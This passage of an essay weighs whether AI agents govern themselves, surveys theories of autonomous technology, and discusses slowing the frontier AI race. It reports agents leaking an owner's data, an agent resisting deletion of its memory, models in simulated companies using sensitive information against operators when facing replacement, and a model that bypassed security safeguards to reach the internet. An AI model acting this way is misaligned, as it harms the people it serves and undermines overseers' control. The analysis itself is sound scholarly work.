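Quinn's answers about the imprisonment of the Hong Kong newspaper owner Jimmy Lai repeatedly broke off with an error message, which Shapira and colleagues attribute to the model's provider. This case is different because the company blocked the action, and Quinn was no more governing itself than a person is when a censor intercepts her letters.

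Other research on self-monitoring is also discouraging. Shapira and colleagues cite Ambig-SWE, a 2026 test in which coding agents seldom asked for clarification of vague tasks and instead went ahead confidently. But Claude Code does stop to ask, especially on complex tasks, so at least some language-model agents can do this. Whether an agent asks may depend heavily on its training and the surrounding software.

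The evidence on whether these agents respond to reasons is mixed. Doug and Mira used the same model and had the same owner, yet when a researcher asked each to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. After they read each other's summaries of the day, Doug warned that the request fitted a suspicious pattern, and Mira agreed to refuse such requests from that researcher in future. Mira changed its stated policy in response to a relevant reason, but only a later request could show whether its conduct had changed too.

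Jarvis refused to reveal the owner's Social Security number when someone asked for it directly, but disclosed it when it was part of a longer email. Disclosure would have harmed the owner equally in both cases, so a system that responded to that harm would have withheld the number both times.

Studies of models' values raise the same doubt. According to Shapira and colleagues, Murthy and colleagues (2025) found that assistant models tend to put being informative ahead of avoiding social harm, but that explicit instructions can reliably reverse the order. This reversal may be appropriate, because an instruction can be a relevant reason. A hospital, for example, might properly tell its assistant to put tact first. More troubling, a 2026 study by Abrams and colleagues found that models' reasoning about conflicting norms varies with how someone frames the question and which references they choose.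 If two descriptions of the same dilemma produce different verdicts, the wording is influencing the choice as well as the reasons.

Ash and Flux did best on commitments in their nine-day conversation. They had instructions to keep replying to each other, but they also designed a protocol for coordinating agents and worked on it together. Ash also had a commitment that seemed to survive pressure. After it published researchers' names without their consent, one of the researchers demanded a series of concessions. Ash removed the names from its memory file and agreed to leave the chat server, but it refused to delete the whole file, saying that it would not "cease existing as a coherent agent".

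Yet Ash also deleted all its memory and instruction files when an impostor told it to. And after repeating for over an hour that it would leave the server, it agreed at once to stay when its owner said it could. Changing course was sensible then, since its owner had the authority to decide. But knowing that Ash had made a commitment was not enough to predict when Ash would keep it, so its commitments were less stable than Bratman's account requires.

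The historical test applies to several layers, including the provider's training, which shapes the model's parameters, and the owner's files, which add a personality and instructions. Shapira and colleagues cite Bhatia and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's values form mainly while it learns to follow instructions and then stay stable when further training adjusts it to people's preferences. They also cite Christian and colleagues (2026), who found that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, kept different biases when built on different base models, even after identical later training.

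These findings suggest that some values are stable, but a value can be stable because its holder keeps endorsing it or because nothing the holder does can change it. An OpenClaw agent cannot rewrite its model's parameters. It can rewrite its instruction files, but other people can also get it to rewrite them. Ash once adopted rules that someone else could edit, and after that person changed them, it tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the chat server. An OpenClaw agent's values come from both the parameters and the files, but it has too little access to the parameters and too little protection for the files.

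Training may not be the kind of bypass Christman has in mind. Children also acquire values before they can object, and his account requires only that they would not reject the process on reflection. A researcher could tell a model how it acquired a value and ask whether it accepts that process, but the answer would come from the parameters the training produced. People's reflection also depends on their upbringing, though most people have had many influences that no single person or company selected.

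### What the functional versions leave out

A bank's fraud detector checks payments and blocks some of them, so it passes the test drawn from Frankfurt. But it has no wish to be one kind of bank rather than another. Frankfurt was interested in a person's relation to her own motives, and the functional version of his test leaves that out and looks only for the blocking. Similarly, a calendar entry persists and can prevent a double booking, but the calendar has not committed itself to anything.

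The test for reasons has a gap too, because someone has to decide which facts are relevant. For Jarvis, the researchers did this by assuming that it should protect its owner. A person who responds to reasons can also dispute what counts as a reason. The historical test leaves out the experience of alienation, as when Nadia finds out about the early wins and feels that her enthusiasm is no longer her own.

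How much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to give an agent access to her mail needs to know only whether its checks work and its commitments last. But autonomy also has a moral role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it protects a person from others who would run her life for her own good. Passing all four tests would not entitle an agent to such protection, because the tests do not establish that anything matters to it. Shapira and colleagues compare the pressure on Ash to emotional abuse, but do not claim that Ash experienced anything.

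### Is anything "up to" an agent?

Self-government requires an agent, and philosophers disagree about whether these systems are agents. Van Lier's *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* follows the philosopher Helen Steward in defining agents as entities that things can be "up to". A cat has to eat, but when it eats, how fast, and which route it takes to the bowl are up to the cat. What is up to it depends on the kind of animal it is, its past and its surroundings. Someone who knows the cat can predict roughly but never exactly what it will do. Van Lier describes this mixture with Edmund Husserl's phrase "indeterminate determinability".

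A language model's output is also partly predictable, because the model usually picks each word partly at random from a list of likely ones. Loaded dice are partly predictable in the same way, so this doesn't show that the model decides anything. Van Lier also raises a better question, which is whether a model can choose not to respond. OpenClaw allows this during a heartbeat, when an agent can report that nothing needs its attention. Not responding was harder in conversation. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it answered whenever somebody new addressed it because it had no way to shut out messages.

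van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, turn the idea into a threshold that does not require life or consciousness. An agent's history, its range of possible actions and its environment must influence what it does, and its actions must in turn change all three. It must also develop new goals. A capuchin monkey that has learned to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack open everything it finds. By this standard, they concluded, the language-model systems of the time were not yet agents, since people still prescribed what they learned and how.

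The OpenClaw agents come closer. They had memory files, could extend their abilities by installing software, and changed the machines they ran on. The coordination protocol also looks like a new goal, although it grew out of an instruction to keep talking. But Ash's case shows a weakness in the threshold. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil count an action as authentic if it results from what the individual system has experienced and learned. By that definition, Ash acted authentically when it followed the altered rules, because its conduct resulted from its own history, even though somebody had tampered with that history. The threshold needs something like Christman's condition to tell learning from manipulation.

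In *Interrogating artificial agency* (January 2025), Wong argued that researchers should establish whether a system is an agent before asking which of its behaviour counts as action. Philosophers can take for granted that healthy adults are agents. For machines, they can examine inner workings or behaviour, but Wong thinks neither is enough alone. Tests of inner structure tend to favour brains like ours, while tests of behaviour count too many things as agents, because people readily see agency even in triangles that move around a screen.

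Wong doubted that ChatGPT was an agent, partly because it did poorly on visual puzzles that test abstract reasoning. In people, a general ability such as conversation rests on many narrower ones, and ChatGPT seemed to have the general ability without some of the narrower ones. Later progress has weakened the evidence from puzzles, but the point about missing abilities still applies, because Ash could describe the fault in its background programs without stopping them. People who notice a problem usually act on it. Wong allows that artificial agency may look very different from ours.

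Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues are more sceptical in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. Philosophers usually explain actions by an agent's beliefs, desires and reasons, and AI agents are not known to have such mental states. Mitchell and her colleagues infer that these systems seem to lack genuine agency. But not knowing whether a system has mental states is more a reason to doubt its agency than to deny it, and elsewhere in the argument they call its agency only "questionable".

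Mitchell and colleagues prefer to speak of levels of autonomy, which rise as people give up control. At the highest level, a system writes and runs new code beyond limits set in advance. The OpenClaw agents wrote and ran their own programs with no restrictions on their tools, so they appear to belong at or near the top of this scale, although Shapira and colleagues put them at level 2 of Mirsky's scale. The two ratings are compatible because Mitchell's scale measures how much control people have handed over, while Mirsky's also measures whether the system detects when it should hand control back.

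Chai and Railton give each system a profile instead of a single verdict. The profile covers seven capacities, each a matter of degree: representing the world, pursuing goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning and monitoring oneself, learning, and exercising all of these without outside control. A sponge larva has a low profile, but it can swim towards light and find a place on a reef to settle, so they see little reason to deny that it is a limited kind of agent. Ash would score far higher than the larva on representation and decision-making. But Ash, which disabled its own mail, is poor at monitoring itself for a system that can write software.

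A system's profile depends on how one defines the dimensions. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* uses eight, and defines autonomy as starting actions without an outside prompt. A system that recommends videos scores low to moderate on autonomy, since it works unsupervised but only when a user turns up. It scores very low on reflexivity, Crook's separate dimension for reflecting on one's goals and reasons. An agent that worked for a week after a single request would be highly autonomous on Chai and Railton's definition but less so on Crook's, because somebody else started it. The OpenClaw agents could start actions themselves but rarely did.

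These positions are largely compatible. One can accept that Ash is an agent in Chai and Railton's limited sense, doubt with Wong that it acts as people do, and agree with Mitchell that nobody has shown it to have beliefs. But being an agent in that limited sense does not make Ash self-governing. Self-governance depends much more on reflection and self-monitoring than on the other capacities, and these agents are weakest in those two.

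### Do the agents only play characters?

Another objection is that these agents have no self that could govern. A language model learns to continue text, including text in which people promise, refuse and apologise. When Ash writes that it will not give up its memory, the model may simply be continuing the story of an AI system that values its memory. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil quote an early version of this view, in which the creators of a simulated town compared its ChatGPT-run inhabitants to animated Disney characters, which can be believable without having genuine agency.

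OpenClaw's design gives the objection some support. During set-up, the owner chooses the agent's name and personality, and the program stores the personality in a file called "SOUL". The same model played Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, and with different files it would have played someone else. Shapira and colleagues also cite research from 2025 suggesting that a model contains several "characters", each with its own values, which different conditions can bring out. Flux once mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself, and posted its source code so that the two could compare. The confusion lasted about six minutes.

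An agent's actions have real effects even if the agent is a character the model plays. Ash's owner had to reinstall the mail program, just as a spectator loses a wallet if an actor playing a thief walks off with it. But the objection is that the agent's commitments belong to the character, so they last only as long as something keeps the model playing it.

People play parts too, and a part can become a way of governing oneself. A nervous young doctor may begin by imitating a calm one, and after some years she is calm. The calm is hers because it holds when nobody expects it of her and because she can judge when it is out of place. The same standard could apply to a machine. Suppose a character kept its commitments across different conversations, noticed when someone tried to rewrite it, and revised itself for reasons it could state and act on. "Only a character" would then be a weak objection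 to saying that it governs itself, though it might still be a good objection to saying that it has feelings. Ash did not meet that standard, because it did not object when an impostor had its files deleted and gave it a new name.

### Why disobedience is not self-government

Refusing an order is a poor sign of self-government, because refusal has many causes and an owner can lose control of a machine without the machine gaining it. A printer with a paper jam does not do what its owner wants. Quinn failed to answer its owner because of a decision by the provider. Ash disabled its owner's mail because somebody else had asked it to.

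An agent that refuses on principle may still be obeying whoever trained it. The agent that would not forge an email address called the practice unethical. It may have weighed the reasons, or its training may have made such refusals very likely in any circumstances, and one refusal is not enough to tell which. It would help to test a different case, such as one where the owner of both accounts asks for a harmless test on a private system. If the agent could tell this from fraud and explain the difference, its original refusal would look more like a judgment.

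Shapira and colleagues also mention more dramatic disobedience, in 2025 experiments by Lynch and colleagues that placed models in simulated companies. When faced with a conflict of goals or the threat of replacement, some models used sensitive information to harm the company. This alarming behavior shows that a model can act against its operator. But a model that pursues a goal at its operator's expense may be no more able to question that goal than AlphaZero is to question winning.

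An agent can obey and still govern itself. A ship's officer governs herself if she follows the captain's orders because she judges that a ship needs one person in command, and would refuse an order to fire on a lifeboat. An artificial agent could be like her if it accepted its owner's authority for reasons it could examine, and could recognise where that authority ended. It would also have to know who its owner was, which Ash sometimes failed to do.

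## Electric power and missile guidance: can a technology follow its own course?

Nobody can switch off a country's electric power the way an owner can switch off a language-model agent. Writers who call technology autonomous mean a whole technology like electric power, including the people involved in it, or all technologies together. They claim that it develops according to its own requirements, independently of what those people want.

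### Ellul and the one best way

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave this idea its most sweeping form in his 1954 book, published in English as *The Technological Society*. The book is about *technique*, his term for all the methods that people have arrived at rationally and that are absolutely efficient for their time. Technique includes steam turbines, but also filing systems, advertising campaigns and multiple-choice exams.

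Earlier societies had techniques too, as Heystee (2023) explains in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*. But people used them in limited areas of life, made little effort to perfect them and seldom learned of better ones from abroad, so they could fit their tools to the way they wanted to live. Ellul thought that this changed around 1800, when several conditions happened to coincide, including a growing population, a suitable economy and a deliberate intention to apply technique. He gave modern technique six main characteristics:

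- *Automatism*: people compare methods by calculation and adopt the most efficient. A manager who finds that one power station makes electricity more cheaply than another has no more to decide than someone working out whether 4 is greater than 3.
- *Self-augmentation*: many people make small improvements without a common plan, and each improvement makes others possible.
- *Monism*: techniques form a single whole, so a society cannot keep the uses it likes and discard the rest.
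- *Linking of techniques*: each technique needs others, as a power station needs mines, railways, banks and engineering schools.
- *Universalism*: technique spreads to every country and into every part of life.
- *Autonomy*: people judge technique by efficiency alone, so morality and politics no longer limit it.

Ellul often wrote about technique as if it were a person, saying for instance that it "tolerates no judgment from without". Heystee explains that Ellul did not mean this literally, because technique exists only in what people and machines do. Heystee mostly writes instead about people performing technical operations, and the argument loses little from the change.

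Automatism is the weakest of the six claims. One power station may produce the most electricity for the money, another may produce the most per tonne of coal, and a third may cause the fewest deaths from smoke per unit of electricity. Somebody has to decide which measure to use before the choice of station can be automatic. Ellul accepted that people still make some real choices, but believed that technical societies increasingly exclude these.

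### Winner on drift, imperatives and reverse adaptation

The political theorist Langdon Winner took Ellul's book as his starting point in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He admitted that the idea of technology out of control is "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, but wanted to find what was reasonable in it. He borrowed Kant's contrast between autonomy and heteronomy, and wrote that to call technology autonomous is to call it "nonheteronomous", meaning that no external law governs it. One would expect human will to be that law. On this definition, technology can be autonomous without having a will of its own if people fail to direct it.

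Winner calls one way of failing drift. He takes an example from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in the Sevettijärvi region of Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher there began using a snowmobile for fishing trips. The herders soon bought snowmobiles too, because they could then round up the reindeer all at once instead of staying close to them all winter. But reindeer that no longer lived near people went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. The machines were also expensive to buy and run, so many families sold their animals, and some herders had to work for wages. These changes very quickly made a highly equal society unequal.

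Nobody chose these results of the herders' decision to use snowmobiles. Winner notes that democratic politics is badly suited to such cases because it relies on people organising to defend their interests, and the losers often do not know they are losing until it is too late. He adds that unforeseen effects are not quite accidents. People expect a new technology to do more than its inventors had in mind, and they hope for pleasant surprises, so they seldom take precautions against unpleasant ones.

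Drift alone is a poor argument for autonomy, since a drifting boat is not steering itself. Winner's *technological imperative* gives the drift some direction, because once people depend on a technology, they have to supply whatever it needs to work. Cars, for example, need factories, repair shops, fuel and roads. Similarly, there was no shortage of donor hearts until surgeons could transplant them.

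In Kant's terms this imperative is only hypothetical, because it applies only to people who want the result, but they may be unable to stop wanting it. Once a city depends on electricity for its water pumps, lifts and hospitals, its inhabitants will think it necessary to have enough power stations, and anyone who objects may seem stupid or malicious. When the inhabitants installed the first electric lamps, they may have had no idea how much they would later have to build.

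Sometimes people go further and change their aims to fit the means they have. Winner calls this *reverse adaptation*. For example, the computers that marked American college entrance tests could read only pencil marks in boxes. Teachers and pupils concentrated on what the tests measured, and officials of the testing organisation began to worry that pupils were no longer learning to write.

Winner describes five patterns of reverse adaptation in large organisations. These organisations control the markets they buy from and sell to, and influence the politicians and regulators meant to supervise them. When they finish one job, they look for another to keep themselves in existence, as NASA did after the moon landings. They stimulate the needs they serve, and they announce threats or shortages that justify their growth. American power companies did both of the last two when they warned of an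 energy crisis while spending millions on advertisements for luxury appliances that used a lot of electricity.

None of this requires machines to have wills, since by a "system" Winner means a large combination of equipment and organisation "with human beings fully present, acting, and thinking". NASA's managers had good reasons to want a new mission, and so did the cities that depended on aerospace contracts. Winner does not claim that every large organisation behaves like this, and his examples cannot show how many do. Historical studies of particular technologies are better evidence of when people can still change a technology's course.

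### How electric power gained momentum

Thomas Hughes, an American historian of technology, wrote the best-known study of this kind, *Networks of Power* (1983). It compares the growth of electricity supply in Chicago, Berlin and London between 1880 and 1930.

Much about electric power was undecided at first. In 1882 Thomas Edison opened a power station in lower Manhattan that supplied direct current at about 110 volts, which suited his lamps. A wire with resistance R carrying a current I loses I²R of power as heat. The power it delivers is the voltage times the current, so raising the voltage tenfold delivers the same power with a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the loss. But engineers had no cheap way to change the voltage of direct current, so Edison's customers had to be within about a mile of the station. With alternating current, one transformer could raise the voltage for transmission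 and another could lower it for the customer.

Direct current remained in use even though alternating current was clearly better over long distances. Companies had already paid for direct-current stations and cables, and engineers found ways to connect them to the new networks. The last direct-current customers in Manhattan kept their supply until 2007.

Engineers in the three cities had much the same knowledge, but they built very different systems. In Chicago, the businessman Samuel Insull bought up his competitors and supplied the city from a few very large stations. In Berlin, one company worked under a contract with the city government. Around the time of the First World War, London had more than sixty suppliers using ten different frequencies of alternating current. Its local authorities wanted to keep control of their supply, and Parliament protected them. Engineers knew that large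 connected systems were cheaper to run, so if technical choices were automatic, as Ellul believed, London should have had a system like Chicago's.

Insull's success also shows how a system can begin to shape the demand it serves. A power company has to build enough capacity for the busiest hour because it cannot easily store electricity. Suppose a station can supply 10 megawatts, and its customers use all of it on winter evenings but average only 2 megawatts. If the company finds factories and shops that use another 3 megawatts on average, all outside the busiest hour, it sells two and a half times as much electricity from the same equipment, and the equipment cost per unit sold falls by 60%. Insull therefore looked for customers who would use power at quiet times, and this gave the company a reason to promote new uses of electricity whether or not anyone had asked for them.

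Hughes used the term *technological momentum* for what happens as such a system grows. Companies borrow money that they can repay only by selling electricity for decades. Universities train engineers in the system's methods, manufacturers make equipment for it, governments write regulations around it, and customers buy appliances that work only with it. All of them then have something to lose if the system changes direction. In a later essay, Hughes concluded that society shapes a young system more than the system shapes society, and that the balance shifts toward the system as it matures. But he denied that even a mature system becomes autonomous.

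One of his examples is a dam at Muscle Shoals in Alabama. The American government began building it during the First World War to power factories that would make nitrates for explosives. The war ended before the dam was ready, and for years politicians argued over what to do with it. In 1933 the government gave it a new purpose by making it part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a programme to develop the whole region.

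People can overcome a technology's momentum if they are willing to pay for the change. In 1926 the British government created a board to connect the country's best power stations in a national grid running at 50 cycles a second. North-east England already had an efficient network, but it ran at 40 cycles. Many electric motors turn at a speed set by the frequency, so 50 cycles would have driven them 25% faster, and engineers had to alter or replace a great deal of equipment. Japan has never adopted a single frequency. Tokyo bought its early generators from a German company and Osaka from an American one, and eastern Japan still runs at 50 cycles while western Japan runs at 60. After the 2011 earthquake shut down power stations in the east, the stations that convert between the two frequencies could bring in only about a gigawatt from the west, roughly the output of one large reactor.

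### Missile accuracy and the people who wanted it

The word "momentum" can mislead, because a ball rolling on a smooth surface keeps going without help, while a power network would soon fail if people stopped repairing it and buying fuel. The history of nuclear missile guidance shows how much continuous effort may be needed to sustain a trend that seems to continue on its own.

A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its guidance system has only the first few minutes to put it on the right course. In inertial guidance, gyroscopes keep track of direction and accelerometers measure changes in speed. A computer uses these measurements to work out the missile's position and velocity without any signal from outside. The usual measure of accuracy is the radius of the circle within which half the warheads should land. This radius was a few kilometres for the first American intercontinental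 missiles, around 1960, and about 100 metres for the MX missile of the 1980s.

MacKenzie argues in *Inventing Accuracy* that missile guidance became more accurate because particular organisations wanted accuracy, paid for it and persuaded others that they needed it. In his account, the improvement was not the natural progress of a technology, although it looks like it.

The value of accuracy depends on the target. The distance at which an explosion can destroy a hardened underground silo grows only with the cube root of the explosion's power, so halving a missile's error has the same effect as making its warhead eight times as powerful. Reducing the error from 2 kilometres to 100 metres is equivalent to multiplying the power by 8,000. This matters a great deal to an air force that plans to destroy enemy missiles in their silos, but much less to a navy whose submarines threaten cities, because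 a city is several kilometres wide. The US Navy put less emphasis on accuracy in its early submarine missiles than the Air Force did in its land-based ones, and it fully adopted the aim of destroying silos only with a later missile, Trident II.

Airlines also used inertial guidance, but an airliner can correct small errors with radio signals as it approaches an airport. Once the equipment was accurate enough, its makers therefore concentrated on reliability and cost. If gyroscopes naturally became more accurate as the technology developed, their accuracy should have kept improving in airliners too.

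According to a review in Books & Culture, MacKenzie found that the laser gyroscope came to dominate aircraft navigation largely through a self-fulfilling prophecy. When companies expect a design to win, they invest in it and neglect the alternatives. The design then improves faster than its rivals, and its success later looks inevitable. Expectations weren't enough on their own, however, because the gyroscope also had to work.

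MacKenzie thought that people overlook this history because they expect something as terrible as nuclear weapons to have grander causes. In a passage that Beauman (2020) reproduces in *from Inventing Accuracy*, he compares nuclear politics to office politics, which seem "intricate, devious, and boring" to an outsider. The idea that technology simply advanced is also easier to remember than the details of which laboratory won which contract.

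If he is right, a missile programme is easier to stop than it looks, because its supporters have to keep winning arguments and budgets. The United States retired the MX in 2005, after its rivalry with Russia had eased. But the programme had lasted through several presidencies, and pointing out that it depended on human decisions would not have been enough to end it.

### Do such theories hide the people responsible?

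Seymour Melman, an American critic of military spending, objected that theories that weapons technology develops autonomously distract attention from the officials who make the decisions. He wrote that men may be captives, "but only of other men", and that anyone who wants to change military policy should find out who makes it and how. MacKenzie's study supports him, because it identifies the laboratories and offices that pushed for missile accuracy.

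Winner grants that the objection makes "a great deal of sense" and that his own approach is one-sided. His main answer compares Karl Marx with later writers. Marx described factory machinery as a monster that drained the life from its workers, but he insisted that a capitalist controlled it. Ellul and later writers doubted that the capitalist's control still matters. On their view, a ruling class may have only what Winner calls "a comfortable seat for the ride", because anyone who replaced it would have to make the same decisions.

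That claim can be tested by looking at what happens when the people in charge change. The results vary. Any manager of Insull's company would have had to worry about idle equipment at quiet times. But the British electricity system took a new direction when Parliament changed the rules, and a navy with different aims asked for a different missile. Theories of autonomous technology do obscure who is responsible when a writer uses them without first checking whether other people could have acted differently.

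Critics also complain that Ellul treats an abstraction as if it could act. Winner answers that social scientists do the same whenever they write about "society", "the family" or "bureaucracy", and that they could hardly manage without such words. He also defends Ellul's habit of writing about technique as if it were alive. The image expresses Ellul's belief that people had put so much of their lives into their methods and machines that neither could now survive without the other.

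The comparison with "bureaucracy" is fair, but it justifies the abstraction only where a writer can restate it in terms of what people do. Hughes can do this. "The grid resists change" means that lenders want their money back, engineers prefer the methods they know, and customers do not want to buy new motors. Ellul's phrase "Technique advocates the entire remaking of life" is much harder to restate in this way.

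The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker challenged the idea that a technology follows its own course. In 1984 they proposed that researchers study how different social groups understand an invention, an approach known as the social construction of technology. In one of their examples, athletic young men saw the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s as an exciting test of skill, while many women and older people saw a machine that threw its riders over the handlebars. Inventors later introduced the air-filled tyre to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists did not consider vibration a problem, and some laughed at the new tyre, but they changed their minds when cyclists using it began winning races. Pinch and Bijker concluded that no single standard of efficiency explained the modern bicycle's success, because the groups disagreed about what a bicycle was for.

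Winner replied in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993) that such studies explain where technologies come from but neglect what they do to people afterwards. They also concentrate on groups that had some influence and leave out those that had none, such as the Skolt herders, who had no part in designing the snowmobile. This is a good criticism of what constructivists chose to study, but it does not restore the idea that inventions follow a fixed path. A technology that could have taken many forms can still leave people with little choice after one form is settled on.

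People's beliefs about technology can also limit their choices. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. Citizens who believe that a technology is unavoidable have no reason to debate it. As with the laser gyroscope, their belief may then help bring about what they expect.

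### Dafoe on competition between societies

In 2015, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now leads safety and governance work on advanced AI at Google DeepMind, argued that the two sides can both be right, but at different scales. Close up, a historian sees people disagreeing, changing their minds and choosing among designs. Over centuries and continents, those choices add up to regular patterns because military and economic competition rewards some and punishes others.

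In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Dafoe recalled that scholars of technology at Cornell, where he began his doctorate, had dismissed such patterns as a subject and told him that nobody serious believed in technological determinism. He agrees with the critics of determinism who say that a technology merely opens a door, but adds that competition "forces us through". He thinks the Cornell scholars' methods, which include interviews and detailed observation, are good for explaining particular decisions but poorly suited to explaining why similar changes happen in so many places.

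The spread of farming is a useful illustration because, as Dafoe notes, it probably made the typical person less healthy. The mechanism works as follows:

1. A new technology gives an advantage in production or war to any group that uses it in a certain way. Farming, for example, feeds more people from the same area of land than hunting and gathering.
2. Some groups ignore the technology, but at least one adopts it.
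3. That group gains people, wealth or military strength.
4. Its rivals then have to adopt the technology too, or they lose land and resources to groups that have.
5. After many rounds, nearly all the surviving societies use the technology, whether or not people in them are better off.

People decide at every step, and a group may decide against farming for good reasons. But its refusal does not stop its neighbours from farming, and they may later outnumber it. In this way, human decisions can produce a course that no person or group controls. Groups could escape the pressure to farm by agreeing to refuse together, but only if each could trust the others to keep the agreement.

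Electricity supply in Britain fits this account well. In London, suppliers kept their small stations for decades because the law protected them from competition. During and after the First World War, official committees compared Britain with its industrial rivals and warned that it needed cheap power to compete, and the national grid followed. A study of one London borough would show mostly local politics, while a comparison of industrial countries would show all of them building large connected networks.

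Competition explains missile guidance less well. Rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union explains why both countries built missiles, but without a nuclear war, planners had to judge whether more accurate ones were worth having from tests and from theories about how such a war might go. With so little feedback from real competition, one would expect office politics to have more influence, as MacKenzie found.

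Dafoe's account also raises a problem for calling technology "autonomous". Winner reasoned that technology is autonomous if human will does not govern it, because human will is the external law one would expect. But competition between societies can also act as an external law. If Dafoe is right, technology as a whole is independent of any one person or country but is still not self-governing, so Kant's term for it would be "heteronomous".

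The evidence for the mechanism is suggestive but mixed. Dafoe points to trends that continue whatever individuals do, such as the steady growth in the number of transistors that fit on a computer chip. He also notes that Germany and Japan returned to their earlier paths of economic growth within about ten years of the devastation of the Second World War. Their recovery shows that growth depended on more than factories and bridges, but education or foreign aid could have sustained it as much as competition. Progress in chips may partly resemble the laser gyroscope's success, because chip makers knew the trend and planned their investments to keep up with it.

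A better test is to compare periods of strong and weak competition. Japan's rulers restricted guns in the seventeenth century, when they had ended a long series of civil wars and faced little threat from abroad. Historians disagree about how far Japan gave guns up, but it did little to improve them for about two hundred years. After American warships arrived in 1853, it began to acquire modern weapons quickly. Dafoe's mechanism predicts both the long pause and the sudden change. Evidence that countries generally adopted useful weapons just as fast when they had no serious rivals would count against it.

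The theory becomes circular if a researcher calls a technology advantageous only because the societies that adopted it survived, since no evidence could then contradict it. The researcher has to measure the advantage separately, for instance by crop yields or the range of a gun, and then check whether societies that refused the technology did worse. The theory also does not cover choices that make no difference to competition, so Japan's two frequencies are not evidence against it. The political scientist Samuel Bagg thinks it quite likely that some Darwinian theory of society is true, but argues that social scientists would not have to change their methods much if it were. A historian who wants to know why London waited so long for cheap power, for example, still has to study Parliament and the boroughs.

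Nuclear weapons may be the hardest case for Dafoe's mechanism. They give a country great military power, and dozens of countries could probably build them, but only nine have them. Germany and Japan are rich and technically advanced, yet neither has built a bomb. A defender of the theory can reasonably answer that American protection reduces the pressure on both. The theory would then fail an important test if both countries lost that protection, faced nuclear-armed rivals for decades, and still refused the bomb without becoming poorer or less secure.

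## The race to build frontier AI: how far people control its course

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose models, nearly all of which are built by a handful of companies. The race among these companies is a good test of whether a technology can develop outside people's control, because several of the people directing the race now say it should slow down.

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, but no leading company stopped. In July, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

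The companies kept training larger and better models. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and "loss" measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI published a record of its models' loss going back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss has fallen over time at both companies.

By 2026 many insiders were worried. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He was also alarmed by an incident in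 which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that month, after one of its internal models bypassed security safeguards and gained access to the internet. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted the time to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay.

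### What six weeks bought

Anthropic postponed one training run by six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put this delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic did not stop its research, so its researchers can keep improving their methods until January, and the run will probably produce a better model than it would have in November.

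Amodei also promised, as an experiment, that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. He suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that researchers can still use the previous model during such a wait, and that it is only slightly worse. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people.) Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving computing power from making models more capable to serving customers and doing safety research.

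| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| Wait 14 days after every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 37 days to superintelligence | Lifland; Gould and Bostock |
| Wait 60 days after every new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| Cap computing power for capabilities at 15% from January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself | Larsen and Dean |

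These figures are less independent than they look. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Larsen and Dean published their rough estimate on the group's blog. The group also favours a much longer slowdown than any company has offered. Still, taking resources away from research would plausibly delay progress more than postponing a single run. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and only the last measure in the table would bring a delay close to that long. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens the proposed slowdown to reducing that speed to 85 km/h.

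Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and his critics can both be right, since a delay can matter a lot to the company and still make little difference to the technology. If Anthropic leads by three months, the delay would halve its lead, but a rival that keeps going would reach the same capabilities at about the same time as before.

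Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway.

### Competition, money and public opinion

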